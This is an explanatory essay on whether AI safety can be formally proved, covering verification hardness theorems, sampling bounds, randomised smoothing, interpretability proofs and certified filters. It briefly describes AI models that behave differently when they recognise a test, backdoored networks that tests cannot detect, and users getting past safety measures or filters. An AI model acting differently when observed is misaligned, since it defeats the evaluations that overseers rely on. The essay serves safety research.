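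Another approach is to verify the program code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the SoftSign activation function, x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic its output always rises with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic the output falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to 15.00000286. A proof for real numbers that the function never decreases therefore doesn't hold for the program.

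One study tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11 per cent of the programs and incorrect ones for 3 per cent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Tools that model rounding exactly therefore handle far smaller networks than tools that reason about real numbers.

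Rounding also complicates counterexamples, since an input very close to the limit may violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it.

In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed region, and they ran the network on it themselves with fixed software versions. If the computed output broke the rule exactly, the counterexample was valid and overruled any "safe" answer from other tools. If the output broke the rule only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the other tools were not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program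 rounds too, so the verdict on borderline inputs is reproducible but depends on the software the organisers chose.

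## Do the hardness results rule out safety proofs for frontier AI models?

The hardness results do not rule out a safety proof for any particular frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), but they do not provide a way to find one. Current models may also lack the properties that people want to prove.

Some recent work draws the stronger conclusion that nobody can prove such a model safe. Three papers offer theorems in support: Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) and Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). A position paper from November 2026, Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, builds on Yao and Agarwal. Put together, the argument has five steps:

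1. A safety guarantee has to cover every input, because attackers will look for the rare ones that cause harm.
2. Frontier models are flexible enough to compute the functions that appear in the hardness proofs.
3. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm decides for every ReLU network whether it satisfies a property on all inputs. For systems that can run any program, no algorithm decides this at all.
4. Testing cannot replace a proof, since a safe system and an unsafe one can agree on every input that anyone has tried.
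5. Therefore, nobody can prove a frontier model safe.

The first four statements are roughly right, but they do not imply the conclusion, because proving a property of one network does not require an algorithm that works for every network.

### One network and a class of networks

Yao's computational theorem concerns policies, which are functions from m-bit inputs to actions, and assumes that they can compute any logical formula. For a given formula, Yao defines a policy that acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The policy is therefore safe on every input if and only if every input makes the formula true. Deciding this is coNP-complete, as is deciding whether a ReLU network satisfies a property on every input.

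Yao extends the result to policies that may fail occasionally. A formula that is false on any of its 2ᵐ inputs is false on at least a 2⁻ᵐ fraction of them, so the problem stays hard for any tolerated failure rate below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao expects society to demand a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ and concludes that verification at this level is intractable. But 10⁻⁹ is below 2⁻ᵐ only when m is at most 29, so the theorem does not cover that tolerance for larger m. When m is 29 or less, there are at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer can check them all.

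Yao also states that safe ReLU networks have measure zero among all possible settings of the weights, so training would almost never find one. The proof fails. It treats the safety margin as a continuous function of the weights, which means that a margin above the required level stays above it after a small enough change in the weights. For example, the output of the earlier network for "X and not X" never exceeds 1/6, so every network with nearly the same weights stays below 1/2, and these networks fill a region of positive volume. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) met the safety threshold, whereas a set of measure zero would be expected to contain none of them.

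The coNP-completeness result describes how the difficulty grows across infinitely many networks. For one network and one property, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the correct answer immediately, even if nobody knows which. In this sense, a single network has no asymptotic complexity. The answer still has a shortest proof in any given format, and the length of that proof and the computation needed to find it may each be small or enormous. The odd-number network from an earlier section has only 604 ReLUs, but its proof needs about 10⁴⁵ leaves in one format and a single sentence in another.

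Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but considers them the right standard for general guarantees. The results are a good objection to any promise of a certifier for all models, but that objection does not apply to a developer who wants to certify only one.

Yao defends worst-case analysis on different grounds, arguing that capable AI systems search for edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case. This is a good reason to require safety on every input. But that requirement already covers the worst input, and the worst case in complexity theory is the network that is hardest to verify. Finding a rare harmful prompt does not make a model one of those hard networks. The worst network matters more when an adversary supplies it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites cryptographic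 work showing that no efficient test can tell some deliberately altered networks from clean ones.

### Verifiers that see only outputs

Agarwal adds what the paper calls a statistical barrier. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if its input, a number from 0 to 1, is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values. If a verifier tests no points in that range, it cannot distinguish them, so a sound verifier must reject the aligned classifier along with the misaligned one.

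Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be sound, fast and complete, but the argument applies only to verifiers that choose inputs and observe the outputs. A verifier that reads the weights can compare θ with 0.05. Agarwal also says that this barrier would remain if P equalled NP, but in that case a fast algorithm that reads the weights would settle every linear property of every ReLU network. Gumbau Mezquita proves that a changing system can evade every "bounded verification scheme". This result has the same limitation, because such a scheme tests the system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs.

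Agarwal's experiment illustrates the difference with a small ReLU network that has two inputs and 32 hidden units. The property is that the output is at least 1/2 whenever both inputs lie between 1/2 and 1. Interval bounds proved this on boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the square, but not on larger ones. Each successful proof covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. Agarwal presents the failures as confirmation of the theorem, but they may come from loose bounds, or the property may be false on part of the square, since the trained network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points. A complete verifier could determine whether the property holds, because the network has at most 529 linear pieces.

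### Undecidability and systems that change themselves

Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Agarwal applies this to transformers that can simulate any program, and acknowledges that deployed language models cannot do this because they have fixed context windows and limited precision. Whether a deployed model has such a property is decidable in principle, but an exhaustive search might have to check 10^500,000 prompts.

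Rice's theorem also applies to ordinary software. Yet programmers have written an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, with formal proofs of its properties, as Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems*. This took enormous effort but did not require an algorithm that could verify every other kernel.

By Gumbau Mezquita's account, Melo and colleagues, in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), would restrict AI to finite machines that always halt, whose behaviour someone could in principle check exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that this makes any one machine decidable, but objects that a universal guarantee must hold for all finite machines, and Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. This does not defeat the proposal, because a developer does not need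 a method for all finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita's other objection, that checking a single machine may take far too long, is more serious, because a guarantee that the system halts does not by itself make a short proof possible.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves. An update rule turns each program into its successor, in a way that depends only on what the program computes. Suppose the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a program that never produces an output counts as unsafe both before and after the update. Then, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

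A small example shows that this inference is wrong. Call a program safe if every output is 0, 1 or 2, and let the update swap the outputs 0 and 1 and change 2 to 3. The theorem applies because the update makes a program that always outputs 2 unsafe. But repeated updates make a program that always outputs 0 alternate between always outputting 1 and always outputting 0, so it stays safe even though it never stops changing.

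A developer could also use an update rule that installs a new version only if it comes with a valid proof of safety. This rule never makes a safe program unsafe, so the theorem does not cover it. Gumbau Mezquita lists such proof requirements among the sacrifices needed for safety. The system must forgo every improvement that it cannot prove safe.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision by another AI does not help, because a supervisor that can judge a general AI must be equally general and therefore needs a supervisor of its own. That may be true of a supervisor that has to work out the answer itself, but a proof checker only has to check a proof it is given. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python program that can check any proof in standard set theory.

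The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) proves that, for large enough n, no fixed formal system can prove that a record of an AI system's behaviour both complies with a policy and has complexity above n. Hasan infers that some compliant records are too complex to certify, but the proof is blocked only by the claim about complexity, and compliance alone may still be provable. Suppose the policy requires the record to begin with a 0. Half of all strings comply, and most of these are nearly as complex as their length allows, but reading the first digit is enough to certify any of them.

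### Building a system together with its proof

The hardness theorems are about verifying a network that already exists, but a developer can choose what to build. Tegmark and Omohundro propose having AI systems discover useful algorithms and then write them as proof-carrying code, which comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would run only such code.

They expect that powerful programs of this kind "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy for formal verification. They nearly agree with the critics on this point, since their claim that safety proofs are possible is about software that would replace today's models.

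In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example of replacing a network with verified code. A network learned to add numbers, an automated tool analysed it and wrote a Python program that did the same, and the researchers proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Unlike addition, much of what a language model does may have no short exact algorithm. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that replacing networks with code would not reduce performance, because they think the advantage of neural networks is in learning, not in running what they have learned. Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious about extracting a model's behaviour in readable form, noting that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

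Their own proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, therefore puts more weight on describing the world than on understanding the network. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

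The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to understand. They consider level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure, enough when the proof is formal, because people then need to understand only the proof checker.

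The verifier can check each output before it has any effect, instead of certifying the AI model on every prompt. Suppose a language model translates a program from C to Rust. The specification is that both programs do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, but the model can look for a translation that it can prove equivalent to the original. If it finds none, the system rejects the translation. The guarantee holds for the code that passes, however many prompts lead the model to write bad code. The computational difficulty still makes the system less useful, because the verifier blocks good outputs that lack a proof, but it no longer makes the system unsafe.

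### The lack of a barrier is not a method

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proofs are necessary. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They reason that, since computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. This is correct if proofs can have any length, because a list of all possible cases is a proof. For a language model, that list would be far too long to be useful. If NP ≠ coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, so failing to find one after a long search does not show that a violation exists.

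Nobody knows whether the important properties of a frontier model have short proofs. Developers train these models to perform well, and nothing in that process favours networks that are easy to reason about. The best verifier in the 2026 competition failed on many questions about small vision transformers, and training for verifiability lowers the accuracy of even small image classifiers.

Tegmark and Omohundro hope to make the proof search manageable by dividing it. If a proof of length 2n splits into two independent proofs of length n, the search covers 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates instead of 2²ⁿ. For n = 50, this reduces about 10³⁰ candidates to about 2 × 10¹⁵. Such splits often exist in software because programmers usually write it in parts with separate purposes. For a trained network, someone first has to find the parts and state what each one guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge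 that many components of AI systems have no formal specification, and point to early methods that infer one automatically.

A simpler problem is that the property may be false. Dalrymple and colleagues report that OpenAI and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. If the property is that a model never gives a certain kind of answer, one prompt that produces such an answer disproves it, and no verification method can prove it until someone changes the model or the system around it.

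### What would the proof have to state?

A proof needs an exact statement, and "safe" has no agreed formal definition for text. Yao's argument centres on this problem, which Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox: people use machine learning where they cannot write down all the rules, but a safety guarantee requires the rules. The observation is sound, but Yao's conclusion that safe machine learning is logically impossible is too strong, because a safety rule can be much simpler than the task. Engineers can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian even though nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise argue that an autonomous vehicle as a whole can have a specification even if its object detector has none.

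Whether a text output is harmful often depends on facts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind. This is harmless until a pathogen emerges that relies on a similar interaction, and then the same answer may help someone do harm. A rule about prompts and answers alone cannot distinguish the two situations. Distinguishing them requires a model of the world, and Großmann objects that the guarantees of Dalrymple and colleagues are only as good as that model.

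Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, develops this objection in most detail. Proofs apply to symbols, and someone has to establish separately that the symbols match the world. Engineers on the Perseverance mission to Mars used formal verification to check the lander's software for internal errors, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. A software proof cannot remove the rest.

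Dickson argues that, for harmful DNA, the world model would have to predict what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the simulation would also need accurate data about their starting state. Google researchers needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) holds that people could not prove a system safe even if they managed to build a safe one. It quotes a related worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof relying on current physics may lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

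One reader of Dickson's essay replied that Dickson attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These properties are far narrower than "causes no harm" and do not require a simulated body. The reader makes a fair point but also concedes much of Dickson's case, because a machine that blocks a list of known pathogens may still produce an unknown one. Hatfield-Dodds similarly welcomes formal verification as one approach among several in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), but criticises papers that claim too much for it.

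None of these objections depends on computational complexity, so they would remain even if P equalled NP and every question about a network could be answered quickly.

### What do stronger AI provers change?

Tegmark and Omohundro based their optimism on progress in automated proof, where they expected AI to overtake people. AI systems had proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in the MetaMath library in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. Automated proof has since advanced much further. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He released the proof, 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November 2026, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean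 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with independent computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

AI can therefore make proofs much easier to find, and the first proof it finds may be hundreds of times longer than necessary. But the length of the shortest proof depends only on the statement and the proof system's rules. If every proof that a network is safe takes at least 10⁴⁵ steps in a given system, a better AI will not find a proof with fewer steps in that system.

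A prover may still find a shorter proof in a richer proof system. Most current verifiers use a proof format that cannot express the one-sentence argument about the odd-number network, but the argument would be short in Lean. An AI that noticed similar regularities in a trained network could prove properties that today's verification tools cannot. Whether large models contain such regularities, and whether these are exact enough for a proof, is an empirical question. The Riemann hypothesis is an encouraging precedent for hard theorems in general, but a less direct one for networks. It can be stated in a few lines and belongs to a theory that mathematicians have developed for more than a century, while a statement about a frontier model includes billions of weights that training produced without regard to any theory.

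Better provers help more when developers design the system and the proof together. Verified software remained rare mainly because it took so much work to write, and AI reduces the work of writing both the code and the proof.

Users still have to check that the theorem is the right one. A mathematician can read the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and confirm that it is the famous conjecture without reading the 76,000 lines below it. But a specification of safe behaviour may itself be thousands of lines long, and a correct proof that a system follows a badly chosen rule gives no protection. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with this too, by proposing and criticising specifications and finding situations where two of them disagree, though people would still have to decide which one they meant.

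## Which weaker or narrower guarantees can large models still have?

Nobody has a method for proving that a frontier model obeys a safety rule on every prompt. A developer can still try to bound how often the model fails, or to certify a small component or a single answer.

### Computing the probability of failure

The failure probability is the chance that an input drawn at random from a stated distribution violates the property. Computing it exactly is at least as hard as certification. For example, 10 of the 16 possible assignments satisfy the four-variable formula from the earlier sections. If a network violates its property on exactly those assignments and all 16 are equally likely, its failure probability is 10/16. Finding this number requires counting the formula's solutions, while certification only requires determining whether one exists.

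In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network violates a property, instead of the exact value. They cite a proof by Marzari and colleagues that computing this probability exactly is #P-complete for uniformly distributed inputs, where #P is the class of problems that count the certificates of an NP problem. They add that this result does not determine which problems are solvable in practice.

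The network for the formula "X" shows how such bounds work:

y(x) = max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − max(0, 1 − 3x)

Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the output y must stay at or below 0.3. The output exceeds this limit when x is above 0.8, so the true failure probability is 0.2. A verifier that cuts the interval into quarters and applies interval arithmetic finds that y is at most 0.25 on the first three and between 0.25 and 0.5 on the last, so the failure probability is at most 0.25. Cutting the last quarter in half shows that every x above 0.875 violates the limit, which gives a lower bound of 0.125. Two more cuts place the failure probability between 0.1875 and 0.21875.

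The method of Boetius and colleagues took an average of 21 seconds on a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. But ACAS Xu has only five inputs, and splitting up the input region would be infeasible for long prompts.

### Bounding the probability by sampling

Sampling works for a network of any size. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after n clean trials, set this equal to 5 per cent:

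(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the failure probability were any higher, n trials would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 1 per cent.

Bounding the failure rate at one in a billion, the level that Yao expects society to demand, takes three billion trials without a failure. At one second per trial, that is 95 years on one machine or 35 days on a thousand. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need 4.7 billion trials in total. A model that meets this standard could still fail about once a day if it answers a billion prompts a day.

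This does not contradict the hardness theorems, because sampling cannot distinguish a failure probability of zero from a very small one. A network that encodes a formula with 300 variables and one satisfying assignment fails on a random assignment with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, so no feasible number of trials would reveal the failure.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the same distribution as real use. An attacker searching for a harmful prompt does not draw from that distribution. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The contest platform AIcrowd warns that a sufficiently capable AI system is unlikely to fall for "honey-pots", tests that tempt it to misbehave. If a model never failed when it suspected a test, and it suspected every test, even three billion trials without a failure would give no information about its failure rate in use.

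### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to obtain a guarantee that holds against an attacker who can move one input a limited distance. It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input x, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, repeats this many times, and returns the label that f gives most often.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if f gives the winning label with probability p > 1/2 under this noise, then g gives the same label at every point within the Euclidean distance

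R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

This is because moving x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how quickly the winning label's share can fall. The share falls fastest if f changes label across a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. If the share starts at p, that boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from x, so the share falls to one half only once x has moved that far.

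As discussed in the first section, a limit on steepness would rule out narrow spikes between test points, but the limit would have to be proved. Averaging over noise imposes such a limit automatically, so smoothing needs no access to the weights and works for any classifier that can feasibly be run many times.

In practice p is estimated by sampling, which limits the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the 3/n rule gives p ≥ 0.99997 and a radius of about 4σ. Reaching 5σ would take about ten million copies. The guarantee also has a 5 per cent risk of error from the sampling bound, and it applies to g, not to f. More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the image, which makes g less accurate.

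The radius is also smaller than it seems. For a colour image with 3,072 values, a Euclidean distance of 1.16 allows every value to change at once by only about 0.02, or five brightness steps out of 255. Text has no obvious equivalent of small numerical noise. Variants of the method delete or replace random words to protect against a limited number of changed words, but an attacker can write an entirely new prompt.

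### Proofs from understanding the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) to prove lower bounds on accuracy averaged over all inputs. These bounds allow some failures, but unlike bounds from sampling, they hold with certainty.

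Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention layer and 8,320 weights. By examining the weights, they found that the models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that receives the most.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check individually. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If a model is right on inputs such as (5, 5, 40, 23) and (17, 17, 40, 23), whatever the order of the first three numbers, it is also right on (5, 17, 40, 23). The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations.

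The table shows averages over the 151 models, with the number of arithmetic operations rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Shorter case analysis | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with two parts of the network approximated | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first. It fails to prove the models correct on roughly 790,000 inputs, although they get only about 13,000 wrong. Testing 10,000 random inputs would typically find eight errors and show with 95 per cent confidence that accuracy is above 99.8 per cent. On this task, the proof is certain, but the accuracy it guarantees is lower.

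Gross and colleagues identify small leftover errors without any visible pattern as the main obstacle. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way. For example, a hundred errors of 0.01 each can add up to 1, but if their signs are independent, the total is usually about 0.1. When Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. The errors can compound further in models with more layers.

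*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading explanations of a network, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. It cites later work by Jaburi and colleagues in the same framework. But Gross and colleagues' own result is for a toy task, and they leave larger models with more kinds of layer to future work.

### Estimates without proof

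Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has worked on this idea since *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which defined heuristic estimators. A heuristic estimator uses a network's structure to make a best guess about its behaviour, which can be wrong. It treats quantities as independent unless someone points out a connection between them.

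*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) applies a heuristic estimator to a transformer that outputs the largest of ten different numbers. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, too many to check. The estimator represents each quantity inside the network by ten values, combines the quantities as if they were independent, and finishes in about three seconds. It estimated that the model gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.99992, while the measured value was 0.99990. After Wu added random noise to the weights, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. The method does not guarantee the direction or size of such errors, and a safety argument would need both.

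### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Heuristic estimates can work in general only if surprising behaviour has an identifiable reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map each 3n-bit input to a different 3n-bit output.

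The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would violate the property with probability 1/1,024, so we would expect about 1,024 violations. The chance of no violations is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit obviously has the property, because it always turns the ten final zeros into ones.

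The conjecture states that some polynomial-time checker, which receives a circuit and a short piece of advice, meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the checker accept.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice does not have to be a proof. Suppose the advice is that a circuit leaves the first ten bits unchanged and that these bits do not affect the others, which look random. Then only 1,024 cases matter, each with a 1/1,024 chance of a violation, so the chance of no violations is about 37 per cent. The checker has to accept such circuits because some of them have the property, although most do not.

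If the checker could never accept a circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. A short reduction shows that deciding the property is coNP-hard. Given a formula with n variables, one can build a circuit that leaves its last n bits unchanged if the first n bits satisfy the formula and flips them otherwise. The circuit has the property exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. (The Center's post says "satisfiable" here, which must be a slip.) Allowing some false acceptances makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP. The Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

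Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. It needs random networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent. They find that very wide networks meet this requirement if the activation function averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Tanh does, but ReLU does not, and a ReLU network's outputs on different inputs become more alike with depth. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from every ReLU fixes this. The surprising property in their version is that no input in a chosen set makes every output negative. Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if the conjecture is false, networks may often contain behaviour that nobody can explain.

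### How far the estimates have got

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases for fully understanding a network. One has ten weights, takes two numbers in turn and outputs which is smaller. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. A hand-built version with every weight equal to 1 or −1 is always right, because its two hidden units end with the values ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and only the unit for the correct answer is positive.

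The trained network has six linear pieces and is always right on four of them. On the other two, weights that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048, which slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers. The error rate can be calculated from this tilt without running the network on any examples, and it is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000.

The Center more or less understands a 32-parameter network too. It has not managed to understand a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers worked out what several of its units compute, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

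Networks with random weights are easier to analyze. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, tracking its means, its correlations and some measures of how far it departs from a normal distribution. For networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers it was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

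The method is especially useful for rare events. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, ordinary sampling is worse than always guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. On networks with four hidden layers, the new method's relative error stayed below 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer than that. But its accuracy guarantees are for networks with random weights, and extending the method to trained networks is an open problem.

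In 2026, the Center and AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes for better estimators, again for random networks, and called the problem for trained networks "remarkably hard". One entrant reported in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that an improved sampling method had beaten the analytic method the team had worked on most.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compares four methods on small trained language models, and none is best in every case. On a four-layer model, GA-AMLS had a loss of 13 on one set of inputs, and the next best method had a loss of 91 (lower is better). On another set, GA-AMLS had a loss of 134, and the method that came second on the first set had a loss of 46.

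Even a good estimator could fail on a network that someone has disguised. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore proposes recording structure as training creates it, instead of looking for it in the finished weights. According to the post, the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this.

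### Certifying a small filter

A developer can also leave the large model unverified and certify a small classifier that screens its prompts or answers. If the surrounding program always blocks what the classifier flags, a proof about the classifier covers the whole system on the certified region, whatever the large model would have done.

SafeNLP, a benchmark in the competition Ladner and colleagues describe, tests classifiers of roughly the right kind. The best tool settled every question about these small networks, but it found violations more often than it proved there were none.

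A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The property covers a box around that list, but the proof does not cover the conversion. A harmful request in unfamiliar words, or in another language, may fall outside every certified box. A certified filter therefore protects only against variations of known requests that fall inside the boxes. Conversely, an input that violates the property may be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces.

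### Checking each output

The previous section described a system that checks a model's translation of a program before using it. The same approach works for any answer that can come with a proof. It guarantees that a particular answer is right, rather than that the model is right on every prompt.

However, the system rejects some correct answers. If a formula is satisfiable, the model can output a satisfying assignment as proof, but if it is unsatisfiable, the shortest proof may be too long to write down, and the system has to reject the correct answer.

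A guarantee about generated code covers only what the specification states. If a model writes a program to sort a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, the program could delete a file or send the list to someone else, unless the specification forbids this or the environment in which the program runs prevents it.

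Sorting has a short, complete specification, as do many tasks in mathematics and parts of software engineering. Developers still depend on filters and tests for medical advice and ordinary conversation, which have no such specification.
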